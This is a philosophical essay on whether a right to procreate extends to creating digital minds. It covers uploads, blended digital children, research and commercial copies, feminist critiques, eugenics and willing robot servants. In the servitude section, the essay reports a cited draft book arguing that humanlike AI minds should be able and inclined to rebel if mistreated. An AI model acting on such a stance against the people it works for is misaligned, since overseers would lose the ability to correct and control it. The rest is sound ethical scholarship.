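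In a second argument, which she calls more speculative, Robeyns says that human beings understand themselves as members of a species that procreates and gives meaning to kinship, rather than as robots or disembodied souls. A policy that denied them the opportunity to procreate would therefore be dehumanising. A mind-creation licence would leave ordinary human reproduction unchanged, so it is hard to see how it could dehumanise a human applicant.

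Dillard objects that a broad right to procreate treats future children as property, because it gives would-be parents exclusive power over the circumstances in which a child comes into existence. He thinks the objection avoids the non-identity problem because it concerns the treatment of future children as a class. The objection is weaker against a right based on rearing, which at least requires the parents to look after the child, than against a right based on the parents' project, which could make the child material for that project.

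### Earl's illusion

Earl thinks there may be no separate right to procreate, because each of these interests is either too weak to support a right or already has a right of its own. Earl assumes that people have moral rights to control their own bodies, to do as they like at home with consenting adults or their own children, to become parents or avoid becoming parents, and to experience or avoid pregnancy. Interfering with procreation usually violates at least one of these rights. Earl thinks they overlap so often that they create the illusion of a further right, and tests this idea with cases in which the state interferes with procreation but leaves all the other rights intact.

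Jada is single and wants to raise a child who is genetically hers, but a medical condition prevents her from carrying a pregnancy. She wants a clinic to fertilise one of her eggs with donor sperm and implant the embryo in a surrogate. Clinics and surrogates are willing, but the law forbids the procedure because it takes up scarce medical resources and keeps orphans waiting longer for parents. Jada appeals to a board and loses.

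The embryo is not part of her body, and nothing was going to happen in her home. Her illness, not the law, prevents her from being pregnant. She can still become a parent by adopting or by using a surrogate who conceives with donor sperm and gives her the child. A right, as Earl defines it, would stop the state from sacrificing her interests merely to make society somewhat better off. Yet Earl doesn't think the state has violated her rights, although the law may be bad policy.

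The second case concerns the right not to procreate. Kotone gives some eggs to a scientist for research, and one of them accidentally develops into an embryo. The law makes all unused embryos available to anyone who will take full responsibility for the child, so an anonymous couple has the embryo implanted against her wishes. She will never be pregnant, have any duties to the child, or lose her anonymity. Earl again finds no violation of the right.

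These cases work against people who derive a right to procreate from the other rights. They are less effective against someone who thinks that genetic parenthood is valuable in itself. The law deprives Jada of a genetic tie to the child she raises, so such a person will say that it wrongs her. Earl can then appeal only to intuition and to the question about Machu Picchu.

Suppose we change Jada's case so that there are no children to adopt and the law bans every kind of surrogacy. Jada now can't become a parent at all, and the law does seem to wrong her. Earl would say that it violates her right to parenthood, while Meijers would say that it violates her right to procreate, because procreation has become her only way to be a parent. Their disagreement about what to call the right would make little difference to an official deciding on a licence, since both would want to know whether the applicant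 could become a parent in some other way.

I think most readers will agree that Kotone's complaint seems stronger than Jada's, because Kotone gave her eggs for research and strangers used them for something else. But she could make much the same complaint if the laboratory had used them to test cosmetics, so her complaint may not be specifically about procreation, which would support Earl. Someone who let a laboratory scan her brain for research and later learned that it was running her upload could make the same complaint.

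Earl still thinks the law should strongly protect reproductive decisions and the state should rarely interfere with them, because in practice interference usually violates some other right. That reason for caution is much weaker for digital minds. The main exception is privacy. If the couple ran their child on a computer at home, they might claim that this was nobody else's business, especially if enforcing the licence meant inspecting the computer.

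Earl argues that the right to procreate is an illusion. To give the right its best chance, Earl assumes that it doesn't protect creating a person whose quality of life would be significantly diminished, even if that life would still be worth living. So even if Earl is wrong and this right exists, a regulator could, without violating the right, refuse to license a digital mind that would have such a life.

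### One child and a thousand copies

Conly is willing to suppose that people need a child for a decent life, although she doubts it. She denies that they need more than one, and compares this to the right to food, which she says is not a right to lobster and champagne. Magnusson's review of *One Child* (2016), the book in which Conly sets out the full argument, lists three interests that Conly thinks might support the right: passing on genes, having a family, and being the moral equal of other people. One child satisfies all three, as long as the limit is the same for everyone.

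Conly considers autonomy separately, because people have a right to do some things they don't need for a decent life. But autonomy does not include a right to do devastating harm, and she thinks having more than one child now does such harm. She cites a United Nations forecast of 11.2 billion people by 2100.

Magnusson accepts much of this but finds the limit of one arbitrary. The harm an extra person does depends on how much they consume, so one child per couple may be too strict a limit in a poor country and too generous in a rich one. He also thinks governments should restrict frivolous consumption first. *Beyond the one-child policy*, another reply to Conly, recommends population policies that fit a richer understanding of people's interests. *On the Human Right to Found a Family* defends a right to have several children. It argues that the case for limits tends to rest on mistakes about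 children's moral status, what parents may claim, or the value of the parent-child relationship.

A digital person who wants a thousand copies of itself would find them harder to justify than parents would a large human family. Each new child brings a new relationship, though Meijers and Robeyns agree with Conly that the first matters most. The copies would start as identical adults, and the thousandth would add very little to what the first had done to continue the original. Magnusson's criticism also applies here, though, because ten copies that each run at a tenth of normal speed may use no more computing power than one copy at full speed. If the worry is about resources, a limit on computing power would be fairer than a limit on numbers.

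### The five applicants compared

| Applicant | Control of the body | Genetic continuity | Gestation | Rearing | Life project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, one upload | Only for the scan | A close copy, but not a descendant | None | None, since the upload is an adult | Possibly strong |
| Couple, blended child | Only for the scans | A plausible substitute | None | Strong, if the child has a childhood | Strong |
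| Researcher | None | None | None | None | Strong, but scientific |
| Company, a million instances | None | None | None | None | Commercial |
| Digital person, a thousand copies | Only if its code counts as its body | An exact copy, but not a descendant | None | None | Possibly strong |

A digital person could try to claim bodily control by arguing that its code is its body. But refusing a license to copy that code would only prevent a second copy from running elsewhere. It would not change the existing code or force the person to do anything.

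Almost every applicant can claim a life project, so that interest can't distinguish the couple from the researcher, or either of them from the novelist with the conscious character. This is a reason not to rely on it. The interest in rearing a child supports only the couple, and only if they have no other good way to become parents. Meijers's argument gives them little support if they could have or adopt a human child, or if other people had already created digital children who needed a home.

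The company might also appeal to an interest that belongs to society as a whole. Meijers thinks that everyone has an interest in there being enough children, because without a next generation nobody would care for the old or staff the hospitals, and many projects would lose their point. In a footnote he allows that aliens who valued similar things could partly take our successors' place in giving those projects meaning. Digital minds could presumably do so too, and a million of them could provide a lot of nursing care. This shared interest might give a government a reason to license someone, but it would not give this company a right to the license.

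## Feminist and reproductive justice critiques

The arguments so far concern whether the state may refuse an individual applicant what they want. Feminist critics of procreative liberty think this focus leaves out much of what determines who has children, including money, race and the habits of doctors and officials. Their criticism could support either side of the debate over licensing the creation of digital minds. Officials could use licensing to exclude people who are poor or whom they dislike, but without it, creating minds might be left to those who can afford the most hardware.

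### A freedom for people who can pay

The law professor Dorothy Roberts reviewed Robertson's *Children of Choice* in 1995 and developed her argument further in *Killing the Black Body* (1997). The book follows the control of Black women's childbearing in the United States from slavery, when owners profited from the children of enslaved women, to the contraceptive implants and welfare cuts of the 1990s. Roberts argues that a right against state interference mainly protects people who already have the means to do what they want, and does nothing about a society that values Black women's children less than other people's.

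In *A Feminist Social Justice Approach to Reproduction-Assisting Technologies*, Callahan and Roberts (1996) report that among American women who sought help with fertility, white women were twice as likely as Black or Hispanic women to get specialised services, and women from better-off households were three times as likely as poorer women. No law kept the others out, so on a purely negative view of liberty nobody had infringed their rights. They argue similarly that the freedom to seek an abortion means almost nothing to a woman who can't pay for a safe procedure.

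Callahan and Roberts also deny that negative liberty keeps the state out. When a surrogate decides to keep the baby, she and the man who hired her both have an interest in the child, and a court that enforces the contract puts public power behind the richer party. They would not make surrogacy a crime, but they would refuse to enforce these contracts and would spend no public money on developing reproductive technologies that were not equally available to everyone.

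A company that makes digital minds without a licence would depend on the state in much the same way, because courts would enforce its contracts and its ownership of the machines. A government that wanted neither to license such a company nor to support it could refuse to help it recover a mind that had left. But this refusal would not help minds that could not leave, and a licence is chiefly meant to protect those minds.

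*Race and the New Reproduction*, a chapter of *Killing the Black Body* (Roberts, 1997), opens with a friend of Roberts who wondered why Roberts followed surrogacy cases on the news, since they had "nothing to do with Black people". In an article of the same title, Roberts (1996) connects in vitro fertilisation to the premium white society places on a genetic tie, which she traces to beliefs in white superiority. She considers three policies: allowing the technique while recognising the part race plays in it, widening access to it, and discouraging its use.

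Digital minds could make unequal access to reproduction worse. If brain scans are expensive at first, the first uploads will be copies of rich people, and their owners could run as many instances as they could afford. The digital population would then be filled with the memories and opinions of the rich. Widening access to in vitro fertilisation lets more people have the children they want. Letting more people create digital minds is a less attractive remedy, because part of the case for a licence is that people may make more minds than anyone will look after.

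### Children as objects of desire

Maura Ryan, a Christian ethicist, raised a different objection in *The Argument for Unlimited Procreative Liberty* (1990). She thinks that a right to whatever child adults want, by any arrangement that will produce one, treats children as objects of desire and fails to respect them as people in their own right. Like Dillard's complaint that a broad right treats future children as property, her objection is most damaging to a right based on the parents' own project.

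*Children as Projects and Persons* (2009) begins with the question of whether someone devoted to climbing Everest deserves more than the usual share of money or leave from work, which is much like Earl's question about Machu Picchu. Parents who answer that a child, unlike a mountain, is a person are no longer basing their claim to extra support on parenting being their project.

The law professor Janet Dolgin has a related fear about people who pay for egg donors or embryo tests in the hope of a clever or good-looking child. In *Birth Rights and Wrongs*, a reply to critics of his book of the same name, Fox (2020) sympathises with her. But he thinks people can reasonably believe that parental love is resilient enough to survive such choices, since many parents who hoped for a tall child love the short one they had.

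That reply assumes that parents have to live with the result. Someone who ordered a digital mind and found it disappointing might edit it, or delete it and start again, before they had time to grow to love it. A licence could forbid this by requiring the applicant to keep the first mind that runs or find it another home. But the application might make Ryan's problem worse, because describing the intended mind trait by trait for a panel to approve is much like ordering a product.

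### Reproductive justice

In 1994 a group of Black women meeting in Chicago coined the term "reproductive justice", combining reproductive rights with social justice. They thought the campaign for legal abortion addressed too little of their lives. Loretta Ross, one of the group, has since described the framework as three rights: the right not to have a child, the right to have a child, and the right to raise one's children in a safe and healthy environment. Knouse (2021), in *Reproductive Indeterminacy and Rights Discourse in Frozen Embryo Disputes*, reports that advocates find the usual emphasis on "choice" too shallow and too narrow.

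In a 2019 opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas treated the high abortion rate among Black Americans as evidence that abortion had become a tool of racist population control, "whatever the reasons" for it. Appleton (2020), in *Accountability, Eugenics, and Reproductive Justice*, answers that for reproductive justice the reasons are what matter. The reasons she lists are low incomes, poor schools, limits on public assistance and difficulty in getting birth control.

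A creator who appeals to this framework cannot claim the right to have a child and ignore the child's right to safe conditions, so rules about how new minds will live fit the framework well. But its advocates would normally want to improve bad conditions, and would not want officials to stop poor people from becoming parents. If the couple who want a blended digital child can't afford the computing time for a full childhood, Birch's panel might refuse them, and Ross could fairly ask why the state does not pay.

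The article *Free to Decide* finds Robertson's negative right insufficient and proposes a positive moral right to reproductive choice, which it applies to fertility treatment and the genetic selection of embryos. Under such a right, a government could perhaps afford to support one digital child per couple, but it could not afford to support every mind that anyone chose to copy, as Saad's point about promises of legal protection implies. Public support would need a limit on numbers, and enforcing that limit would probably require something close to a licence.

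### Robertson's reply

Robertson answered Roberts in *Reproduction and Rights* by separating rights from policy. He says that broad speculation about how a practice will affect society or relations between the sexes may not justify limiting a fundamental right, though it may well help a government choose between a punitive policy and a gentler one. On public funding for fertility treatment, he cites two papers by Dan Brock. Robertson can therefore agree that poor women should have more help and still deny that their exclusion is a reason to restrict anyone else.

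This is a good answer to people who want bans, but Callahan and Roberts say that few feminists do. It does little to answer the complaint about money, because a government can drop a policy at the next budget more easily than it can drop a right. Robertson also notes that Roberts objects to his asking whether birth in bad circumstances harms a child instead of calling for better social programmes. He regards the question about harm as the crucial one, and it probably is for a regulator deciding a single application, but the programmes matter at least as much for a legislature deciding how digital minds will live.

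He is more persuasive about the dangers of his critics' method. He says people have committed many evils in the name of protecting social and political relationships, and he cites *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation. A panel told to protect social relationships could refuse to license a digital mind for almost any reason. Callahan and Roberts partly agree, accepting that policing every use of reproductive technology might do more harm than it prevented.

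Robertson had also called some objections to paid surrogacy merely symbolic. Callahan and Roberts reply that lower pay, poverty and exclusion are tangible, and that a practice which helps to keep a group subordinate harms its members even if nobody can predict who will suffer what. They add that Robertson makes a moral judgement of his own when he protects only the pursuit of "normal, healthy offspring". They seem plainly right on that last point. Their account of harm would be hard to use in judging a single licence application, because one couple's digital child changes very little. It is better suited to writing the rules, when regulators can consider the combined effects of a million similar decisions.

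A right against the state can be of little use when private providers control the means of reproduction. Robertson says in a footnote that a single man may have a right "in a narrow theoretical sense" to hire a surrogate, but that clinics and agencies may turn him away because the child would have no mother. Even if the state required no licence to create a digital mind, the companies that owned the brain scanners and data centres could also turn applicants away, and those with only a negative right would have no complaint against the state.

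### Private selection and eugenics

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children and which children they have. American states once forcibly sterilised people for this purpose. Dov Fox distinguishes those programmes from the decisions of individual families, which he calls "voluntary, individualistic, and state-neutral" (quoted in Appleton).

Fox also sees how such decisions can add up. In a 2008 article, quoted in his reply to critics, he argued that a market in eggs, sperm and embryos graded by trait makes the features of future children "exchangeable, tradable, and rankable". If most customers rank those features the same way, the market can move a population towards what the eugenicists wanted without anyone ordering it. In *Reproducing Race in an Era of Reckoning* (2021), Fox observes that most of the men sperm banks pay are white, and that people looking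 for donors of colour have trouble finding them.

Fox (2016), in *Selective Procreation in Public and Private Law*, recommends a mixed regime in which subsidies and malpractice suits protect selection while special taxes, counselling requirements and limits on advertising restrain it. He does not conclude that the state should forbid selection, and he objects to special limits on people who need help to conceive, since they are already at a disadvantage. Appleton wants him to go further and ask why parents prefer the traits they do. She doubts that their choices are as voluntary and neutral as he says.

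Customers for digital minds could act on shared preferences far faster than parents can, as in Bostrom and Shulman's example of an underclass copied from one compliant individual. A licence could prevent this by capping the number of instances or requiring that minds be able to refuse tasks.

A licence that sets standards for minds gives the state an official view of which minds should exist. In *The Illiberality of Liberal Eugenics* (2009), Fox argues that liberals already let the state compel health care and basic education for the sake of children's autonomy, and that the same reasoning would let it compel safe genetic interventions that improve resistance to disease or general cognitive functioning. He intends this as a reductio, to show that something in liberal theory is wrong. A regulator of digital minds might expand its standards in a similar way, first requiring that new minds not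 be miserable and later that they be resilient and reasonably clever.

The regulator could apply only the first rule, since it can test for suffering and inspect living conditions without ranking minds by ability. Keeping to that limit would still be hard, because outsiders often think disabled people's lives are worse than disabled people themselves report, and an official assessing an unfamiliar kind of mind would have even less evidence.

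### Who would pay for a licence

Suppose that each application requires an expert assessment costing £20,000. The couple might spend all their savings on it. If one assessment covered every instance of the same mind, the company would pay two pence for each of its million. A flat fee is therefore easiest on the applicant that most worries supporters of licensing. Charging for each instance would raise the company's bill to £20 billion but leave the couple's unchanged, so a government could combine that charge with a waiver for people who wanted to make one child.

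Exemptions also have to be drawn carefully. *Donorsexuality After Dobbs* describes American sperm donors who risk fines or prison unless they follow expensive rules written for commercial sperm banks or show that the recipient is "a sexually intimate partner". The exemption spares conventional couples but leaves everyone else to pay for compliance or risk punishment. A mind-creation licence that exempted "families" would need a definition of a family, and applicants with the least conventional households would have to argue that they met it.

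Discretion can exclude people whom a fee would not. *Equal Liberty* (Rao 2008) describes an Italian law that limited fertility treatment to infertile couples who were heterosexual, of childbearing age, and either married or "stable". Even a neutrally worded rule can have unequal effects. Callahan and Roberts write that drug use in pregnancy seemed to be about equally common among American women of all races, yet Black women were nearly ten times as likely as others to be reported to child welfare agencies. A panel deciding who would be a good keeper of a digital mind might well repeat this pattern.

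Meijers's argument depends heavily on whether an applicant could become a parent in some other way, which is also easy to misjudge. American courts often ask this question when separated couples dispute their frozen embryos. Knouse complains that judges seem to treat anyone not proven sterile as able to have a child without the embryos. She gives a live birth rate of only 41 to 43 per cent for women under 35 who use in vitro fertilisation. A licensing panel would be no better than the courts at predicting whether an applicant could have a human child.

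Poor applicants would not necessarily do better without a licence. Fox says that barber shops are better regulated than the American fertility industry, and Callahan and Roberts's figures show how unequal access to that industry was. High prices can exclude people even without regulation. The comparison does not show that licensing would have made access fairer, and the cost of a licence would be added to the price.

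Relying on lawsuits would not spare the poor either. Fox admits that clinics would pass the cost of damages on to other patients and could add needless safeguards for fear of large awards. He agrees with one critic that the power to revoke a clinic's licence might deter bad practice better than lawsuits do. The digital equivalent would be to license the firms that scan brains and host minds, but not their customers. The couple would then face no panel, although they would pay some of the firm's costs. The weakness is that someone who built a mind on a home computer would need no licence.

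### Borrowing claims from women's bodies

Much of the moral force of reproductive rights comes from what states have done to women's bodies by sterilising women or making them continue pregnancies. People who want to run software have suffered nothing comparable, so they may not be entitled to make the same claims.

The best argument for extending procreative liberty to the creation of digital minds is that the law may already protect reproduction outside the body. Benjamin (2020), in *Ectogenesis*, argues that the American constitutional right is broad enough to cover gestation in an artificial womb. If so, the right protects decisions about having children wherever the process takes place, and a couple could argue that using a server is only one step further from the body. They might also argue from equality. Shulamith Firestone, whom Benjamin discusses, thought in 1970 that artificial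 wombs could free women from a division of labour based on biology, and the parents of a digital child would have no such division to begin with.

Yet Benjamin has in mind, among others, women who have no uterus or for whom pregnancy would be dangerous. A ban on artificial wombs could force some of them to choose between a risk to their bodies and having no genetic child. Refusing to license a digital mind does not force anyone to make that choice.

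Borrowing the claim may also weaken it for women. A company that invoked women's control of their bodies to defend making a million instances would give courts a reason to read the right narrowly. Andrea Dworkin, who was far more hostile to artificial wombs than Firestone, warned in 1983 that they would make women "biologically expendable" and put reproduction under men's control. Roberts's history also weakens the company's argument. Slave owners wanted enslaved women to have more children because they would own those children, and a firm that makes minds to sell their labour has a similar motive. A mind that others can copy, edit or confine has a stronger case for borrowing a claim about control of the body than the firm does.

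Human applicants have a stronger claim to equal treatment. A gay or poor couple could insist that officials judge them by the same published criteria as everyone else and give reasons they can challenge. This claim is close to Quigley's right to equal concern and respect, and it doesn't depend on anything happening to the applicant's body.

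## Whether making a digital mind is reproduction or manufacture

A couple who want to create a digital mind can demand the same treatment as other would-be parents only if creating one counts as having a child. An official might reply that making a mind on a server is manufacture, not reproduction, and that requiring a licence for it is no more an attack on the family than requiring one to make medicines.

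Comparisons with reproduction or manufacture are easy to make badly. In *Illicit Reasons and Means for Reproduction*, the law professor Michael Shapiro (1996) complains about critics who say that surrogacy is like selling toasters and conclude that it turns children into commodities. How alike two things are depends on both the features they share and those they don't, so anyone comparing them has to say which features count and why. Sperm and eggs differ a great deal if the question is how hard they are to collect, but much less if two genetic parents are fighting over a frozen embryo.

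In ordinary reproduction, a new individual descends from parents, chance determines much of what it will be like, and the parents bring it up. In ordinary manufacture, someone designs a product in detail, makes it for some use, sells it, and usually makes many of them. None of these seven features is decisive alone. A farmer who has a son to work the land is still reproducing, and so is a salmon that lays thousands of eggs. The children whom slave owners sold had also come from ordinary reproduction.

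The table compares five ways of making a new being. Model training produces today's AI models. In training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model does well on examples and tasks that its developers picked.

| Feature | IVF | Embryo selection | Cloning | Uploading | Model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent from a parent | Usually two genetic parents | Usually two genetic parents | One | One, the person scanned | None, unless an earlier model counts |
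| Chance in the outcome | A great deal | Less, since parents pick from a batch | Little in the genes, more in the upbringing | Almost none at the start | A fair amount |
| Detailed design | None | None, only choice | Choice of a whole set of genes | None, only copying | Of the data and goals, not of the result |
| Purpose of use | Rare | Occasional, as with a tissue donor for a sibling | Possible | Possible | Normal |
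| Sale | Of treatment | Of treatment | Of treatment, perhaps of donors' cells | Possible | Normal, usually as access |
| Number made | One or a few | One or a few | Few, because each needs a womb | No fixed limit | One model, any number of instances |
| Parental relation afterwards | Normal | Normal | Normal, but with a twin | Unnecessary | Absent today |

Uploading is further from ordinary reproduction than cloning is, because an upload would begin with the memories of the person copied. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass 1998), an attack on human cloning, points out that a clone of Mel Gibson would arrive hairless and toothless like any other baby. Training is harder to classify. Nobody writes the numbers it produces, so a trained mind might surprise its makers as much as a child surprises its parents, but it would have no parent in the ordinary sense.

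### Whether a maker can be the equal of what it makes

The theologian Oliver O'Donovan (2022), in *Begotten or Made?*, a set of lectures from 1983, takes the distinction from the Nicene Creed, which calls the Son of God "begotten, not made". The creed's authors meant that the Son shares the Father's nature. O'Donovan finds a similar pattern in human life. Parents do not decide what their child is, except by being human themselves. A table or a symphony, by contrast, is whatever its maker wants it to be, and it remains at the maker's disposal. He concludes that people can have fellowship with what they beget, but that what they make can never be their equal. (He thinks that God makes human beings too, so they are at God's disposal.)

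In *Begotten or Made?*, Oliver O'Donovan worries about fertility treatment and distinguishes between using technique to help people procreate and turning procreation into a technique. According to The Gospel Coalition's review of the book, he regards randomness as one of the main things that separate the two. He also argues that healthy life should be left alone unless there are good reasons to intervene. That would put the burden of proof on the person who wants to intervene, whereas Robertson puts it on the state.

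O'Donovan's argument works better for a table than for an upload. A table has no mind, so it couldn't be anyone's equal even if nobody had made it. An upload is mentally almost identical to its original, and a woman who uploads herself determines what the upload will be like mainly through who she already is. She has begotten it if begetting means producing one's like. She has also made it if making means having the product at one's disposal and she can pause or delete the upload. O'Donovan would probably reply that people share a bodily nature, which the upload lacks.

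Kass makes the argument without relying on religious doctrine. He says that parents who conceive in the usual way form a child by what they are, while people who clone form one by what they intend. The maker of any product stands above it, "not as an equal but as a superior", however good the product is. Parents normally accept whatever child arrives and have hopes for it, whereas people who clone a basketball player have expectations of the child. Kass regards this as despotism even when it is kindly meant, and he expects commerce to make it worse. He imagines an infertile couple who ask a doctor to clone one of them. The doctor, who part-owns the cloning company, shows them a catalogue of more talented donors.

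A friend asked Kass whether he would defend asexual reproduction if it were the natural human way. He replied that human life, and even the higher forms of animal life, could not have existed without sex. Only bacteria, algae, fungi and some simple invertebrates reproduce asexually. When one of them divides, nothing dies, whereas creatures that mate produce their own replacements. A digital person who copied itself looks like a counterexample, because it would be a mind of human complexity that reproduces by dividing. Kass could reply that it owes its complexity to human beings who did mate.

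Kass also gives weight to disgust, which he thinks can express wisdom that people cannot put into words, though he admits that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. Feelings about machines also depend heavily on how the machines look, which is a further reason to doubt disgust as a guide to digital minds. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) describe Schwitzgebel's visit to a Disneyland show starring ASIMO, a small robot with big dark eyes. By the end he would have been very reluctant to shoot it, although he thought it no more conscious than a laptop. A mind with real feelings might get much less sympathy if it were housed in an ugly box.

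In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) argues against choosing genes to give a child some talent, without appealing to God or disgust. Ambitious parents have always pushed their children, but largely by talking, and a child who has heard their reasons can later reject them. If a child adopts the plan behind the genetic choice as its own, Habermas sees no loss of freedom, but a child who hates the plan can neither argue with it nor undo it. The relationship is also permanently unequal, because the designed person can never change places with the designer. He thinks that people can regard one another as equals only if no one depends permanently on another in this way. He makes an exception for preventing extreme evils, since parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree to that.

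Habermas thinks a democratic law could not put this right by taking the choice away from individual parents. A law that imposed particular traits would invade citizens' private lives, and one that only permitted design would leave the parents as responsible as before. Applied to a mind-creation licence, his argument counts against official standards for intelligence or good character, but a standard that excluded only severe suffering would fall under his exception.

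Habermas's argument changes when the designed person is software. Nobody can easily rewrite a person's genome after birth, but a digital mind might be able to rewrite its own settings. It might even be able to redesign its maker, if the maker later became an upload. His objection would then lose much of its force. But the maker might instead keep editing the mind whenever the mind disagreed, which no human parent can do to a child. Equality between them would depend less on how the mind began than on who could change it afterwards, and a licence could require the maker to give up the power to edit it.

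### Origin and moral status

Bostrom holds that how a being came into existence, including by deliberate design, has no effect on its moral status. Schwitzgebel and Garza support this with a story about a society in which some people were built as infants from raw materials and grew up without they or their friends knowing it. If these people have the same psychology and relationships as everybody else, it would be a cruel mistake to assign them a lower moral status when the truth came out.

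This is a good answer to O'Donovan if he means that a made being has a lower standing. It is less effective against Kass and Habermas, who can accept that a clone or a designed child has the same standing as anyone else. They object that the maker treats that person as an inferior, an objection that makes sense only if the two are equals.

The principle also gives the maker no right to create a mind. Suppose a clinic steals a couple's embryo and implants it in a stranger. The child has the same moral status as any other child, but the clinic still had no right to do this. An applicant who cites Bostrom has shown what others would owe the new mind, but not that anyone may create it.

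Most of Bostrom's other principles restrict makers. He says the interests of existing people should guide the creation of new ones. He distinguishes beings that will exist from those that merely could, so refusing a licence wrongs no mind, but it is wrong to set up a mechanism that will hurt a future mind. Makers also have some reason to create the possible mind whose life will go best. They share responsibility for what a mind does to the extent that they control what it is like, although a competent mind remains fully responsible for its own acts. A company that designs a mind in detail therefore bears more responsibility for what it does than a couple bear for a child whose traits they leave largely to chance.

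The philosopher John Basl, in *The Ethics of Creating Artificial Consciousness*, offers makers more support. Basl sees nothing intrinsically wrong with creating an artificial consciousness, any more than with having children, as long as the scientists and society treat it properly. But Basl thinks there is reason to expect that they won't, and so favours a presumption against creating such minds without adequate protections. An activity can require a licence without being intrinsically wrong, as driving does.

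### From a parent's duties to a parent's rights

Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a humanlike mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription, and tells the robot to be thankful for the time it has had. They compare the owner with Ana and Vijay, who have a son, give him eight happy years, and then painlessly kill him because they would prefer to buy a boat. The boy owes his existence to his parents, but that does not entitle them to kill him.

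They conclude that makers would owe such a robot more than they owe a human stranger, because the makers would be responsible for its existence and many of its features. MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) quotes an essay in which Schwitzgebel says the relation would resemble that between parent and child. According to the article, people would probably not feel such a bond, since parents' devotion is partly hormonal, and it suggests giving the robots expressive faces and only four limbs.

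Schwitzgebel and Garza think the parallel with parents fits best when a mind could not survive without its maker and the maker shapes it as it grows, and less well when the mind has mature judgement from the start. An employer's duties would usually be too weak a model. They propose the duties of a god for someone who runs a simulated world and can send its inhabitants disasters or raise their dead.

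Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, doubts that a mind with adult abilities would regard its makers as parents, since it would not need them and might know more than they did. He suggests that artificial children could grow up gradually if their parents moved their memories into increasingly "adult" devices, and he would forbid making a robot child that was fully intelligent from the start. Like Habermas, he accepts education but rejects programming, because children can later question what their parents taught them. The couple who want a blended digital child could meet these conditions if they chose to.

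Even if creators would owe a digital mind what parents owe a child, it hardly follows that they have a right to create one. Would-be creators might argue that parental duties imply parental rights, which is partly plausible. People who have to look after a child need some authority over where it lives and what it learns, so a duty of care may well bring a right to rear. But both the duty and the right begin when the child exists. A man who fathers a child by accident owes it support, and nobody infers that he had a right to be careless. A driver who injures a pedestrian acquires duties to that pedestrian without acquiring a right to drive unlicensed. Similarly, the person running the simulated world would owe more than anyone, but that hardly gives people a right to take on that role.

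If anything, the duties favour a licence, because an official can check in advance whether the applicant will be able to meet them. Schwitzgebel and Garza also think people share responsibility when they knowingly or negligently accept policies that harm their society's AIs, which gives voters a reason to want some regulation.

Kass would not extend the right to reproduce this far in any case. He accepts it as a protection against forced sterilisation, but thinks a community may forbid surrogacy or the sale of babies without violating it. He wants people to reconsider the presumption in favour of a familiar freedom when it starts to involve troubling practices that nobody had in mind. Robertson extends the right wherever a new technique serves the old interests, and Kass objects that this reasoning has no stopping point. The objection is not quite fair to Robertson's later work, which gives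 little or no protection to cloning by fertile people.

### Minds that want to serve

A company that wants its digital minds to work may hope to escape criticism by designing them to enjoy the work. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, the philosopher Steve Petersen defends creating robots that want to serve human ends, against writers who think unpaid robot labour would be a new form of slavery. That fear dates back to the Karel Čapek play about robot servants that gave us the word "robot", as Petersen notes in *Designing People to Serve*. Critics ask whether it would also be permissible to engineer humans who are eager to serve. Petersen replies that few ethical views can explain why engineering such humans would be wrong, and that those explanations do not apply to robots.

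Schwitzgebel and Garza's *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) explains why the argument is attractive. The servants would be happy, and if their wish to serve survived careful reflection, they would also be choosing their lives freely, like someone who enjoys washing dishes for a living.

Schwitzgebel and Garza begin their reply with Douglas Adams's talking cow, which offers itself to diners as the dish of the day. The cow consents to being eaten and wants nothing else. But its mind is as good as the diners', and its designers have made it believe, mistakenly, that its life matters less than their dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that any AI with human-level moral status should have a proper sense of its own worth. They think a robot butler that would gladly burn off its legs to make its owner smile probably fails this standard too.

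They find another case harder. A conscious space probe wakes in orbit, and its first thought is to dive into the Sun and send back data until it dissolves in ecstasy. The mission is worthwhile, and the probe is not servile to anyone. They compare it with a probe that has robot parents, goes to robot school, considers other careers and then chooses the same mission. The two could be identical except in their memories, but only the one that grew up has had a chance to want something else. They recommend giving any mind that can reflect on its values enough time and experience to change them. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) also concludes that designing willing servants would violate their autonomy. *Humanlike* (Schwitzgebel, 2026), a draft book, goes further and argues that such minds should be able and inclined to rebel if people mistreat them.

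Schwitzgebel and Garza seem right about the cow. Their case against the first probe is weaker, because no mind, including a human child's, chooses the values with which it starts to reflect. A regulator could still make both of their standards conditions of a licence. A company would probably dislike the second, since it couldn't rely on workers who might change their minds. If Petersen is right instead, making happy servants may be permissible, but the company would still be making them for their work, so it couldn't base a right to do so on procreation.

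### The decisive feature in each case

One way to find the decisive feature is to change the features of each case separately and see when the verdict changes.

The couple come closest to reproduction. Their child would descend from both of them, and blending their two scans could leave many of its traits to chance. But their plan to raise the child matters most. If the blend were to start work as an adult the next morning, the couple would look more like a firm with an unusual way of making its product. They would also move towards manufacture if they specified every trait, although they would still be parents if they then raised the child.

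The woman who wants an upload of herself would be duplicating a person, which is neither ordinary reproduction nor ordinary manufacture. Habermas takes from Hannah Arendt the idea that every birth begins something new, but the woman's upload would begin in the middle of a life. The lack of a parental relation between her and the upload decides her case. If her scan could instead produce an infant with her temperament but none of her memories, and she raised it, she would be much like a woman raising her own clone.

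Making a digital mind in order to study it falls on the side of manufacture, even if the researcher makes only one, sells nothing and leaves a good deal to chance. If the researcher grew fond of the mind and cared for it after the experiment, that would be more like adopting a child than having one, and the original project would still have been manufacture.

The company has nearly all the marks of manufacture, the most striking being the number of minds it makes. Yet a single mind that worked for a single customer would still be a product, even if the company charged nothing, because here too the classification depends on the purpose for which the mind is made.

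The digital person's copies would descend directly from it, so making one copy is closer to reproduction than the woman's upload is. But it is reproduction like a bacterium's division, without the upbringing that is the main support for the human right. If the digital person made a thousand copies, its reason for making them would matter more than the number. Making them to survive accidents would be what simple organisms do, while making them to hire out would be manufacture, even though the copies were identical to the original.

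## Article 12 of the European Convention and prior permission

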